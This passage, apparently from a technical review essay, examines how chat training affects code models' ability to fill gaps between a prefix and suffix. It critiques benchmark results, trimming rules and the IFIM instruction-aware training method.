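| DeepSeek 6.7B | −20.8 points | +4.3 points |
| DeepSeek 33B | +2.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Qwen 7B | −9.1 points | −6.5 points |

For the two smaller DeepSeek models, the counts and the scores point in opposite directions. A drop of 37.9 points would require at least 391 gaps that only the base model fills, but DeepSeek 1.3B has 48.

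One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated the scores before trimming the answers and the counts afterward. If so, DeepSeek's chat models would be slightly better than the base models at writing the missing line and much worse at stopping after it. That would fit the failure analysis, but it is a guess. Until someone reruns the test, the 61% relative loss that Chang and colleagues highlight for DeepSeek 1.3B is weak evidence.

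The counts also contradict the small gains reported for DeepSeek 6.7B and 33B on BigCodeBench-Complete, implying losses of 2 points and 1 point instead. None of DeepSeek's differences on that test is statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that chat training had little effect on its scores there.

The paper also contains smaller errors. It gives DeepSeek 1.3B's relative loss on SAFIM as 20.38%, but a fall from 47.47 to 26.82 is a loss of 43.5%. The four categories for the base Qwen 7B's failures on HumanEval Infilling add up to only 90%, so five of the 50 failures are missing. Even if all five were redundant code, that category's share would be 20%, far below the chat version's 48%.

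### Twelve checkpoints

The official chat models show only the end result of chat training, so Chang and colleagues trained Qwen 7B's base version themselves to see how the loss of gap-filling ability develops. They used the public data and scripts of Magicoder, a 2023 code model. The first stage has 75,000 examples that a language model wrote from snippets of real code. The second has 110,000 examples made by rewriting simple instructions into harder ones. They saved seven checkpoints in the first stage and five in the second.

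These are some of the infilling scores, with the official chat model for comparison:

| Version of Qwen 7B | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval-Infilling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.95 | 47.95 | 79.94 | 66.3 |
| 5% of stage one | 72.22 | 46.50 | 78.37 | 65.7 |
| End of stage one | 71.35 | 46.90 | 78.22 | 65.5 |
| 40% of stage two | 70.47 | 37.44 | 77.71 | 61.9 |
| 80% of stage two | 71.25 | 50.93 | 77.51 | 66.6 |
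| End of stage two | 70.09 | 45.25 | 77.12 | 64.2 |
| Official chat version | 61.86 | 46.35 | 74.93 | 61.0 |

Averaged over the checkpoints in each stage, infilling scores were about 2% below their original value in both stages. The decline varied widely between benchmarks. ClassEval-Infilling was below its base score at all twelve checkpoints, but HumanEval Infilling and SAFIM were each above theirs at four.

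The model's SAFIM score dropped from 50.45% to 37.44% between two neighbouring checkpoints in stage two, then recovered to 48.17% at the next. With 17,720 gaps, the margin of error is less than one point, so the choice of gaps can't explain the swing. The model may have started adding extra code and then stopped, but there is no failure analysis of the checkpoints to confirm this. Repeating the training with a different random order would show whether the dip at the 40% checkpoint recurs.

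The completion averages contain another error. Chang and colleagues give the base model's average as 42.98, but its two listed scores, 39.74 and 35.85, average 37.8. With the correct baseline, the first-stage gain is about 21%, not 6.86%, and the second-stage gain is about 17%, not 2.65%. Even the corrected average is misleading, because by the end of training the ClassEval-Completion score had risen to 59.34% while the BigCodeBench-Complete score had fallen to 27.90%.

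The tests that Chang and colleagues label "instruction following" mostly check whether a model can solve a programming problem stated in a chat message. After only 5% of stage one, the model solved 81.7% of HumanEval in this format, and its infilling average had fallen by less than a point. The average for these tests rose by 6 points from the first stage to the second, with almost all of the gain coming from DS-1000, a set of data science problems. The system prompt for DS-1000 told the model to output only code, so some of the gain may come from following that instruction more reliably, which the test doesn't score separately.

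### Why the official models lost more

The checkpoints show that a model can learn to answer programming requests in chat without losing much of its ability to fill gaps, so chat training probably doesn't make losses of 12 or 53 points unavoidable.

But the experiment is a poor stand-in for official chat training. Hui and colleagues trained Qwen's chat models on tens of millions of lower-quality examples, then on millions of better ones, and then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The Magicoder data has only 185,000 examples. The two kinds of training had opposite effects on BigCodeBench-Complete. The official 7B chat model gained almost 7 points over the base model, while the experiment's last checkpoint lost almost 12. The experiment also used only a 7B Qwen model, whose official chat version lost just 1.6 points on SAFIM. It therefore does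 little to explain why the 32B version lost 12, and it is even weaker evidence about DeepSeek.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek 33B, whose chat version still reproduces 79.47% of the missing lines in ClassEval exactly. It can still use a prefix and suffix, but it may have lost the narrower ability to stop at the right point.

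DeepSeek's training may explain this. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, put half of the pretraining documents into FIM format and ended each of these with an end-of-text marker. For chat training, they used 2 billion tokens of instructions and responses and ended each turn with a new marker. They mention no infilling examples at this stage. The chat model may have learned to use the new marker where the old one belongs. If the test software doesn't recognize the new marker as a signal to stop, the model will keep writing.

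The base version of DeepSeek 33B must usually have stopped in the right place, because its score rose by only about one point when Gong and colleagues trimmed its answers on SAFIM's blocks. Looking at the chat version's untrimmed answers would show whether the new marker appears just before the extra code.

Qwen's chat training included infilling. Hui and colleagues parsed source files into syntax trees, removed expressions, statements and functions, and turned the results into instruction examples in the FIM format. They wanted to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs, since most chat examples are short. They describe these examples as a small part of the data but don't give a number.

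This could well explain why Qwen held up better on SAFIM, whose gaps are also units of syntax. Qwen almost certainly had more chat training than DeepSeek, so the amount of training can't be the reason. At just 200 tokens each, 10 million examples would match DeepSeek's 2 billion tokens.

But the infilling examples didn't fully protect Qwen, since the 32B chat model still lost 12 points on the test that most resembles them. The two families also differ in pretraining data, preference training and markers, any of which could matter. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the infilling examples, and score both versions before and after trimming.

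Another way to test for forgetting is to measure how quickly retraining restores the skill. Bavarian and colleagues needed 50 billion tokens to add FIM to a model that had never learned it. If a chat model recovered after a few thousand infilling examples, it would probably have kept most of the skill. *From Output to Evaluation* (2025) describes this kind of retraining with about a million examples, though they were formatted as chat prompts.

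## NVIDIA's experiment: chat models and the edges of the gap

If chat training leaves the ability to fill gaps mostly intact, some extra training on gaps should restore it. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg of NVIDIA tested this in *From Output to Evaluation* (May 2025). They used the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of 2024's Qwen2.5-Coder, and their prompts asked for the missing middle in words instead of marking it with FIM tokens.

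NVIDIA's prompt shows the prefix and suffix and asks for the middle section. It requires that the three pieces form complete code without syntax errors, that the end of the middle not overlap the start of the suffix, and that the model not add explanations or notes.

These rules are scope instructions, even though they don't mention a number of lines. Every gap implies that the model should write up to the suffix and then stop. Here the prompt includes that instruction explicitly, so a model that repeats the suffix has disobeyed it.

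Ahmad and colleagues score the answers both raw and trimmed. An answer that fails raw but passes after trimming contained the right code plus extra output. They don't report adherence, but the difference between the two scores is a rough measure of how often a model broke the scope rules while still producing the right code.

### Right code, too much of it

These are the chat models' scores before any extra training. Each cell gives the raw pass@1 in percent, then the trimmed one.

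| Type of gap | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling: one line | 47.1 / 53.3 | 43.9 / 46.7 | 74.7 / 77.0 |
| HumanEval Infilling: several lines | 22.4 / 24.3 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| HumanEval Infilling: random span | 0.9 / 12.4 | 3.4 / 12.2 | 5.9 / 22.7 |
| **HumanEval Infilling average** | 23.5 / 30.0 | 25.0 / 28.8 | 42.8 / 52.2 |
| SAFIM, Python: algorithm block | 3.5 / 4.0 | 7.2 / 12.7 | 19.0 / 19.5 |
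| SAFIM, Python: condition | 0 / 14.4 | 0 / 15.1 | 1.7 / 25.3 |
| SAFIM, Python: library call | 0 / 22.1 | 2.2 / 43.7 | 10.0 / 45.9 |
| **SAFIM average** | 1.2 / 13.5 | 3.1 / 23.8 | 10.2 / 30.2 |

The problem is clearest in the library calls. The 14B model wrote the right call in at least 43.7% of the gaps, but its untrimmed answer was right in only 2.2% of them.

The zeros for conditions look like a systematic error. To fill the gap in `while b > 0:`, the model has to write only `b > 0`, because the colon is already in the suffix. A chat model may well write the whole line instead. Even a stray line break at the end of the answer would push the colon onto the next line and break the program.

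Trimming doesn't fix most of the failures in whole-line gaps, though. The 7B model filled only 53.3% of the single-line gaps even after trimming. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, which used FIM tokens and no chat template, the same model scored 61.9% and the 14B model scored 54.9%. The 32B model did slightly better with the worded prompt, scoring 74.7% raw compared with 70.3% with FIM tokens, so a large enough model can apparently handle an unfamiliar request.

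Some newer models do much better when asked in words to fill in missing code. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on search-and-replace edits, report that Qwen3-Coder-480B (2025) scored 69.6% on SAFIM when prompted this way in chat, while the general-purpose Qwen3-235B scored only 39.3%. Developers have also started to train models directly for this task. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples that put FIM tokens inside the chat template.

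### Trimming with the answer key

Each type of gap has its own trimming rule:

| Type of gap | What the rule keeps |
|---|---|
| One line | The first line that isn't blank or a comment |
| Several lines | As many lines as the reference has, not counting blank lines and comments |
| Random span | Everything except text that repeats the end of the prefix or the start of the suffix |
| SAFIM block | As many whole lines from the start as form a block that fits the file |
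| SAFIM condition or call | The shortest piece from the start that forms an expression and fits the file |

The SAFIM rules here follow Gong and colleagues' description. Ahmad and colleagues' summary instead says that blocks are cut to one line and calls are cut at the first closing parenthesis. The second rule would turn `Embedding(len(words), size)` into `Embedding(len(words)`. Ahmad and colleagues used SAFIM's released code for the evaluation, so the mistake is probably only in their summary.

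The rules for HumanEval Infilling can spoil correct answers. One of its functions counts the even and odd digits of a number, and the gap is the line that starts the loop:

```python
    for i in str(abs(num)):
```

One of NVIDIA's fine-tuned models wrote five lines instead. The first four turn the number into text, dropping any minus sign, and the fifth loops over that text. The code is longer than necessary, but it is correct and fits the suffix.

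The trimming rule keeps only the first line, `if num < 0:`. The counting code in the suffix, which belongs inside the loop, ends up inside that condition. In outline, the function becomes:

```
set both counts to zero
if num < 0:
    if digit i is even, add one to the even count
    otherwise, add one to the odd count
give back both counts
```

The trimmed function is valid Python, but it returns two zeros for every positive number and crashes on every negative one because `i` is undefined. The benchmark records a failure that the model didn't cause.

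The five-line answer should fail if the programmer had asked for exactly one line, but the prompt included no such request. Taking a line count from the reference adds a scope constraint that the model wasn't given.

In *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction*, Ding et al. (2024) object that such rules use knowledge of the reference, which a code editor doesn't have. They tested four base models from 2023 and 2024 on SAFIM with and without trimming. Without trimming, the models' average scores fell by 1.8 to 5.2 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's fell the most.

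They also tried to teach models where the gap ends. While a model trains on a middle of M tokens, a small added component predicts what fraction is left after token t:

fraction left = (M − t) / M

After the second of five tokens, the correct prediction is 3/5, the fraction still to be written. Training penalizes errors in this prediction as well as errors in the next token, and the extra component is discarded afterward. Untrimmed SAFIM scores were 0.5 to 2.3 points higher than after the same amount of ordinary training. That is roughly a quarter to a half of what the models had lost without trimming, so better length prediction solves only part of the problem.

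*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for invented names and other hallucinations in gap-filling, still trims the output of the base models StarCoder2 and CodeLlama to the reference's length, on the grounds that they haven't learned where to stop from instruction tuning. Chang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, since chat training made Qwen 7B more likely to write extra code.

### A million practice gaps

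For the extra training, Ahmad and colleagues collected documented Python functions from GitHub and removed duplicates and benchmark problems. They then asked Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024, to split each function into prefix, middle and suffix. The middle could be a random span, an algorithm block, a control-flow expression, a library call or the right-hand side of an assignment. They kept only the examples whose three pieces added up to the original function, which left about one million.

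They trained both the base and chat versions for 5,000 steps of 256 examples each, a little more than one pass through the data. They used the same prompt for training and testing.

| Model after training | HumanEval Infilling, raw / trimmed | SAFIM (Python), raw / trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, from base | 63.1 / 63.6 | 42.4 / 44.7 |
| 7B, from chat | 64.4 / 64.2 | 44.4 / 45.5 |
| 14B, from base | 65.4 / 65.0 | 42.4 / 44.0 |
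| 14B, from chat | 67.6 / 66.6 | 46.6 / 47.9 |
| 32B, from base | 68.6 / 68.1 | 47.4 / 49.5 |
| 32B, from chat | 69.6 / 69.4 | 48.2 / 49.3 |

The 7B chat model's raw average rose from 23.5% to 64.4% on HumanEval Infilling and from 1.2% to 44.4% on SAFIM. The 32B model started much higher and improved less, by 27 points on HumanEval Infilling and 38 on SAFIM.

The models trained from chat versions also scored slightly higher than those trained from base versions. Across three sizes and six types of gap, they had the higher raw score in 17 of 18 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The exception was the 7B model on gaps of several lines.

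Taking several gaps from each function increased the data to five million examples but didn't significantly improve the models, and training for more than about one pass over the data made them worse. Ahmad and colleagues recommend collecting a wider variety of functions instead.

The training data closely match the tests, since Mixtral's list of middles includes all three of SAFIM's categories and the random spans from HumanEval Infilling. So part of the gain may come from learning where these benchmarks' middles start and end, such as whether a condition includes its colon.

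### Stopping in the middle of a line

After training, trimming lowered every score for whole-line gaps on HumanEval Infilling. The 7B chat model's single-line score fell from 91.6% to 88.7%, or about 30 fewer correct answers out of 1,033. Its score on gaps of several lines fell from 67.4% to 61.0%.

Random spans went the other way:

| Model trained from the chat version | Random spans, raw | Random spans, trimmed |
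|---|---|---|
| 7B | 34.2% | 43.0% |
| 14B | 37.6% | 46.8% |
| 32B | 37.6% | 48.0% |

When a gap covers whole lines, the model can finish a statement and stop before the next line, but a random span can end anywhere, even inside a word. Suppose the gap in the deposit function covers `entries.app` and the suffix begins with `end(-fee)`. If the model writes the familiar name `entries.append`, the result is `entries.appendend(-fee)`, and the program crashes.

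Tokens make this harder because a model usually handles a common word like `append` as one or two tokens, so it gets little practice at stopping after `app`. Bavarian and colleagues trained models on middles cut at different kinds of boundary, then tested them on random spans. The pass rate was 1.5% for the model trained on whole lines, 10.2% for the one trained on whole tokens, and 32.1% for the one trained on cuts between any two characters.

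NVIDIA's prompt allowed Mixtral to cut at any character, but a language model asked for a random span may rarely cut a word in half. If so, the training examples would contain few of the cases that cause the most trouble. It would be easy to count the cuts inside words and, if there are too few, to make them with a random number generator.

Trimming still improved scores on conditions in SAFIM, by about 5 to 6 points for the models trained from chat versions. It didn't help with library calls, even though they can also start or end partway through a line. A call's closing parenthesis may make the stopping point easier to recognize.

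Ahmad and colleagues recommend removing only the text that overlaps with the prefix or suffix. This rule needs no reference, so an editor could use it, and it would repair `appendend` by deleting the repeated `end`. But the code they print for it deletes any overlap, even a single character that belongs there. Consider this gap:

```
Prefix:   entries.append(
Middle:   max(amount, 0)
Suffix:   )
```

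The middle is complete, but it ends with a closing parenthesis and the suffix starts with one. The rule deletes the first parenthesis and leaves `entries.append(max(amount, 0)`, a syntax error. The rule clearly fixes more random spans than it breaks, but the trimmed scores probably still count some correct answers as wrong.

### Unused or forgotten?

After the same practice, the chat models finished level with the base models or slightly ahead. We might expect them to finish behind if chat training had destroyed much of their ability to fill gaps, so this suggests that they still had the ability but hadn't been using it.

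Research on forgetting makes this plausible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on new people, its accuracy on the original ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To see how much knowledge remained, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100%. When they ran the same test at the end of the training on new people, accuracy still recovered to 96%.

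That experiment is convincing because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. The model couldn't have learned the tested facts from the retraining, so it must have kept them. Filling gaps is different, because training on a million examples can teach a model to fill gaps it has never seen. NVIDIA's chat models might have recovered an old skill, learned it again, or done some of both.

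The chat models seem to have learned something new. After training, they correctly filled 92% to 95% of single-line gaps, while Chang and colleagues measured 71% to 73% for the original base models with FIM tokens. Recovering a forgotten skill wouldn't by itself take a model past the base model's score. Two models that learn from the same million examples could also end up performing about equally well, even if one had forgotten much more at the start.

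The small amount of training is some evidence for recovery. Each example had at most 4,096 tokens, so the whole run used at most 5.2 billion, and probably far fewer because most functions are short. Bavarian and colleagues needed far more, 50 billion, to add FIM to a model without it. But they also found that much less training gives a model some ability to fill gaps, and Qwen's far more extensive pretraining may let it learn faster.

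The prompt could also hide weaker gap-filling in the chat versions. A worded request in a fixed format resembles what these models see in chat training, so they may have had an advantage that offset the weakness.

Hui and colleagues report that Qwen's chat training included some infilling examples, which may be why the skill survived. The result is therefore weak evidence about models whose chat training leaves infilling out.

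SAFIM gives a less encouraging picture of the recovery. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test the base models before training them, but Zhang and colleagues tested the 32B base model with FIM tokens in all four of SAFIM's languages:

| Type of gap | Original 32B base model, four languages | 32B chat model after NVIDIA's training, Python, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm block | 62.9% | 31.6% |
| Condition | 75.5% | 36.7% |
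| Library call | 76.4% | 76.2% |

The library-call scores match almost exactly, but the scores for blocks and conditions are only about half as high. SAFIM's Python tasks may be harder than the rest. The unit tests, which decide the scores for blocks and conditions but not for library calls, may also not have run properly. If neither explanation is right, the training restored much less of the ability than the HumanEval Infilling scores suggest.

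Hidden and lost abilities can also coexist. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then on data that omitted some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences that used those rules, but their internal representations of the rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) likewise found a quick, reversible loss of access to facts followed by slow erosion, and they point out that accuracy at one moment can't distinguish the two.

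The tests with FIM tokens are the better evidence that Qwen kept the ability. The three chat models still filled most single-line gaps without retraining, so they can't have forgotten most of it. NVIDIA's result is consistent with this but adds less support than it first appears to.

A stronger experiment would give the same practice to a base model, its chat version and a similar model that had never trained on FIM before, then test all three every few hundred steps. If the chat model improved much faster than the model without FIM, it would have kept something useful from its earlier FIM training. NVIDIA reports only the final scores. DeepSeek-Coder would also be a good family to test, because its chat versions lost far more on SAFIM than Qwen's did.

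### Obedience or habit

The training taught the models to stop at the suffix more often, but it may not have taught them to follow instructions about scope. Every training example came with the same rules, and every correct answer filled exactly the gap, so a model could learn to fill the gap while ignoring the rules. Ahmad and colleagues didn't run the trained models without the rules, so their results don't show how much the rules helped.

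They also tested only Python, and none of the prompts asked for a particular algorithm, structure or number of lines. A trained model might fill the loop in the deposit function perfectly and still ignore a request to use a while loop, or to write only the first line. Asking for just part of the gap would be a good test, because a model that had only learned to keep writing until it reached the suffix would fail it.

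## IFIM: giving the instruction its own place in the input

NVIDIA's training examples all came with the same rules, so a model could learn to fill gaps without using those rules. *Bridging Developer Instructions and Code Completion Through Instruction-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Paradigm* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces instruction-aware fill-in-the-middle (IFIM), which trains models with a different instruction for every gap and gives the instruction its own section next to the prefix and suffix. The paper first appeared in September 2025, was revised in 2026, and also goes by the title *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*.

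IFIM is meant for gaps where the programmer's intent isn't clear from the surrounding code. A model can't be certain from the deposit function whether to drop the withdrawals, count them as zero or copy everything. Earlier work by Sun found that most completions programmers reject come from cases like this. A comment can supply the missing intent, but a base model has only learned to predict what usually follows such a comment in public code.

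### A fourth section with its own marker

An IFIM input for the deposit function looks like this, in the order that Qwen2.5-Coder uses:

```
(marker: the prefix begins)
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    entries = []
(marker: the suffix begins)
    entries.append(-fee)
    return sum(entries)
(marker: the instruction begins)
filter out negative numbers
(marker: the middle begins)
```

The only new marker is the one that opens the instruction. Sun and colleagues use a rare token from the model's existing vocabulary for it, so the vocabulary doesn't have to grow. If the programmer gives no instruction, the editor leaves out the instruction section and the input is an ordinary FIM input.

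During training, the model adjusts its parameters to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the examples:

log P(M | P, S, I)

The P outside the brackets stands for probability. Inside them, M is the middle, P the prefix, S the suffix and I the instruction. Since the model writes one token at a time, the quantity is a sum over the tokens m₁, m₂, … of the middle:

log P(M | P, S, I) = Σ log P(mₜ | P, S, I, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁)

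Ordinary FIM training has the same objective without the I. Suppose a model gives the filtering loop a probability of 10% when it sees only the code around the gap, and 80% when it also sees the instruction. The natural logarithm of the probability rises from about −2.3 to about −0.2, so training pushes the model to use the instruction.

Comments in ordinary files provide a much weaker training signal. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which only a small fraction of comments describe what the code does, while the rest are licence notices, reminders and messages to teammates. A base model therefore shouldn't rely on them too heavily. But the text after the new marker describes the middle in nearly every training example.

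Programmers would still type the instruction at the cursor. Sun and colleagues suggest starting it with `#!` so the editor can tell it from a normal comment, move it into the instruction section, and delete it from the file once the programmer accepts the code.

### Instructions about what, not how

The training set has 122,900 examples, 70% of them in Python. Sun and colleagues took the code from two public collections of programming exercises, OSS-Instruct and Evol-CodeAlpaca, and discarded the instructions that came with it. They removed one to three consecutive lines from each piece of code. GPT-4.1 then saw the whole piece, with the removed lines marked, and described in one sentence what those lines achieve. (The abstract names GPT-4o instead.)

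They removed instructions longer than a sentence and examples that matched problems in common benchmarks. They kept some vague or very short instructions because programmers write those too.

GPT-4.1 was prompted to focus on inputs, outputs and logic "without prescribing how to implement it". "Filter out negative numbers" fits that description, unlike "use a while loop". So most of the instructions in IFIM's training data describe what the code should do, while C3-Bench's specify how to do it (implementation constraints) or how much to write (scope constraints). A model could become very good at following the first kind of instruction without getting better at following C3-Bench's.

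The training took little compute. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (2024) on a machine with two 48 GB graphics cards. Two passes over the data, at 256 examples per update, required about 960 updates.

### Two test sets

Sun and colleagues built their tests from two existing benchmarks:

- **The HumanEval-based set** has 312 tasks from HumanEval Infilling. They removed the docstrings to make the tasks harder, which also leaves more for an instruction to explain.
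- **The repository set** has 256 tasks from RepoMasterEval, a benchmark of gaps in real projects. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses that benchmark to evaluate its commercial completion models, and pass rates on it correlate closely with how often users accept completions. Because of limited computing resources, the models see only 20 lines of code on each side of the gap.

GPT-4.1 wrote the test instructions with the same prompt used for the training instructions. Two of the researchers then reviewed them separately and rewrote the poor ones. Their agreement score was 0.72. Unit tests determine pass@1 on both sets.

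The kind of gap in the HumanEval-based set isn't entirely clear. Sun and colleagues say the set was sampled from 1,640 single-line tasks, but Bavarian and colleagues count 1,033 single-line gaps in HumanEval Infilling and 1,640 gaps with random boundaries. The sample size fits the larger pool, since the usual formula for a 5% margin of error gives 312 tasks from a pool of 1,640 and 281 from a pool of 1,033.

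The results, however, suggest that not many of the gaps started partway through a line. For the base models, Sun and colleagues added the instruction as a comment at the end of the prefix. In a gap that started mid-line, this would have turned the rest of the line into a comment. Many such gaps should have lowered the base models' scores, but the scores rose sharply.

### The gain from the instruction

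On the HumanEval-based set, DeepSeek-Coder's base version passed 68.6% of the tasks without the instruction and 84.6% with it, a gain of 16.0 points. Qwen's base version went from 76.0% to 91.0%. These are the gains for each version of the two models, in points of pass@1:

| Version | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Base | 16.0 | 15.0 |
| IFIM | 17.0 | 19.5 |

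If the instruction-following learned in chat training carried over to filling gaps in code, the chat versions should gain more from an instruction than the base versions, which never had that training, but they gained less. With an instruction, the chat version of Qwen completed only three more tasks out of 312, which is hard to distinguish from no gain.

A plain comment above the gap fixed half of the base DeepSeek model's failures and more than 60% of the base Qwen model's, which is more than one might expect from models said to treat comments as noise. C3-Bench's comparison with and without instructions left out base models, so this result is better evidence that they use comments. For short gaps and clear descriptions, many programmers would find a base model good enough.

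### Why the chat versions' gains may be misleading

As in C3-Bench, the chat versions received a chat prompt and the base versions received a prompt with FIM tokens. DeepSeek's chat version scored only 39.4% even with the instruction.

An instruction can improve a model's score less when the model often fails for other reasons. Suppose a chat model damages the surrounding code in half of its answers by repeating the suffix or adding an explanation. Those answers fail whatever the instruction is, so an instruction that would have added 16 points can add only about 8, even if the model understands it perfectly.

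This could easily account for DeepSeek's result. Adding the instruction raised the chat version's score from 29.8% to 39.4%, a factor of 1.32, compared with 1.23 for the base version. If badly placed code caused most of the failures, the chat version made at least as much use of the instruction as the base version did. Chang and colleagues' failure analysis supports this, since redundant code caused nearly all of the same chat model's sampled failures on HumanEval Infilling.

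If mistakes in the middle itself caused the failures, the chat version looks much worse. It fixed about 14% of the tasks it had failed without the instruction, compared with 51% for the base version.

Trimming the answers would help separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues report no post-processing. *From Output to Evaluation* showed that trimming matters a good deal for chat models. Untrimmed answers from Qwen 7B's chat version did far worse there on random spans than on single lines, so uncertainty about which gaps the HumanEval-based set contains affects the chat versions far more than the others. Sun and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens. If that limit applied to the chat versions, any introductory text in an answer might have used up the space for the code.

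A fairer comparison would give the chat versions the same FIM input as the base versions, with the instruction in a comment, and report the scores before and after trimming. A full test of transfer would also need matching chat tasks with the same instructions.

### What IFIM training added

IFIM training raised DeepSeek's score with the instruction from 84.6% to 93.6% and Qwen's from 91.0% to 95.8%. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of better instruction-following, but DeepSeek's score without an instruction rose by about as much.

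The paper gives two scores for DeepSeek's IFIM version without an instruction. One is 76.6%, from the comparison of input orders, which gives the 17.0-point gain in the table above. The other is 78.2%, from the main results, which would make the gain 15.4 points, slightly less than the base version's 16.0. Judging by these differences in points, the training made DeepSeek better at filling gaps but hardly changed how much an instruction helps.

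Qwen is a clearer success because nearly all of its improvement depends on the instruction. Without an instruction, its score barely changed (76.0% before the training and 76.3% after).

Plain subtraction may be too harsh on DeepSeek, because a model that already passes most tasks has less room to gain. Another way to measure it is to take the failures without an instruction and ask what share the instruction fixes:

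share fixed = gain from the instruction / (100 − pass@1 without the instruction)

The share rose from 51% to 73% (or 71% with the other figure) for DeepSeek and from 63% to 82% for Qwen. By this measure, both models learned to use the instruction better. The remaining failures are probably harder than average, so these increases are quite convincing.

The repository set gives much less support:

| Model | Pass@1 without the instruction | Pass@1 with the instruction | Gain (points) |
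|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, IFIM | 16.0% | 21.1% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 10.2% | 18.4% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, IFIM | 13.3% | 20.3% | 7.0 |

After IFIM training, DeepSeek's score nearly doubled with the instruction and more than doubled without it. The instruction helped DeepSeek solve 9 more tasks before the training and 13 more after it. For Qwen, the gain was 21 tasks before and 18 after. Differences of three or four tasks can easily be chance, so on real projects IFIM made these models better at completion without clearly making them better at following instructions.

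All four versions still failed at least about four-fifths of these tasks. The model gets only 20 lines on either side of the middle, which often leave out the project's definition of a class or function that the middle has to use, and a one-sentence instruction won't supply it. The gain might be larger in an editor that supplied more of the file.

### The same code without the instructions

To check whether extra practice on short gaps explained the improvement, Sun and colleagues also trained both models on the same code in the ordinary FIM format, with no instructions. This training barely changed their scores on the HumanEval-based set when the instruction was given in a comment. DeepSeek stayed at 84.6%, and Qwen fell from 91.0% to 90.8%.

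This is good evidence that the instructions made the difference, at least on that set. Training with instructions apparently helped DeepSeek even on tasks that had none. It passed 72.4% of those tasks after training without instructions, compared with 76.6% or 78.2% after IFIM training. One possible reason is that many middles are predictable only with an instruction, so training a model to reproduce them from the surrounding code alone teaches it to guess.

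In the control experiment on the repository set, Qwen's score with an instruction dropped from 18.4% to 0.4%, or one task out of 256. Sun and colleagues call this catastrophic degradation. They argue that training on short, self-contained functions without instructions can make a model worse at code from real projects, and that IFIM's instructions protect against this.

Their explanation could account for a modest drop, but a technical fault seems a more likely cause of a near-total collapse. The same model still passed 90.8% of the HumanEval-based tasks, and DeepSeek's score on the repository set only fell from 10.9% to 10.5% after the same treatment. The score could be near zero because the model had started to write past the end of the gap, or because the input for longer files was faulty. Reading a handful of the 255 failures would probably reveal the cause, but until someone does, the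 collapse is poor evidence for IFIM.

Another Qwen run went wrong when half of the examples had instructions. It scored 73.4% on the HumanEval-based set with an instruction, while the runs with instructions in a quarter and three-quarters of the examples both scored 94.9%. An even mixture shouldn't be worse than both of the others, so Qwen's training was probably unstable. If so, one run per setting isn't enough to compare settings that differ by a few points.

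### Where to put the instruction

Sun and colleagues tried the instruction section in four places for each model. DeepSeek-Coder's FIM format has the marker for the gap between the prefix and the suffix, and the model writes the middle after both. These are the scores on the HumanEval-based set with the instruction:

| Position of the instruction | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Before everything else | 92.6% | 78.2% |
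| Just after the prefix | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Just before the suffix (DeepSeek) or just after it (Qwen) | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| At the very end, after the last FIM marker | 92.3% | 93.6% |

Sun and colleagues recommend putting the instruction immediately before the marker for the middle, the position that gave each model its highest score. They reason that the instruction then comes right before the code the model has to write. That is true of Qwen but not of DeepSeek, where the whole suffix comes between the instruction and the new code. DeepSeek's four scores are within two points of each other, or about six tasks, so they don't show that any position is better.

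The one large difference is the drop to 78.2% when the instruction comes before Qwen's prefix. This model still used the instruction but had become worse at filling gaps. Without an instruction, it scored only 60.3%, almost 16 points below the base version. Adding the instruction raised its score by 17.9 points, compared with 15.0 for the base version. The instruction's position may not have caused the drop, since the unsuccessful half-and-half run had a similar gain of 17.6 points. Training the model again with the instruction before the prefix would settle whether it did.

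Putting the instruction late can also save time. Completion software reuses stored calculations for the part of the input that hasn't changed since the last request. Each token's calculations depend on everything before it, so editing an instruction at the start forces the software to recalculate the whole file. If the instruction comes after both the prefix and the suffix, the software can reuse nearly everything.

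### Training on comments instead

A simpler approach would be to keep the instruction in a comment and train the model to follow such comments. Sun and colleagues tested this with the same examples, adding each instruction to the end of the prefix as a comment. On the HumanEval-based set, this training lowered DeepSeek's score from the base version's 84.6% to 79.0%, far below the 93.6% it reached with IFIM. On the repository set, its score fell from 10.9% to 4.3%. Qwen's score fell from 91.0% to 88.5% on the HumanEval-based set and rose from 18.4% to 18.8% on the repository set.

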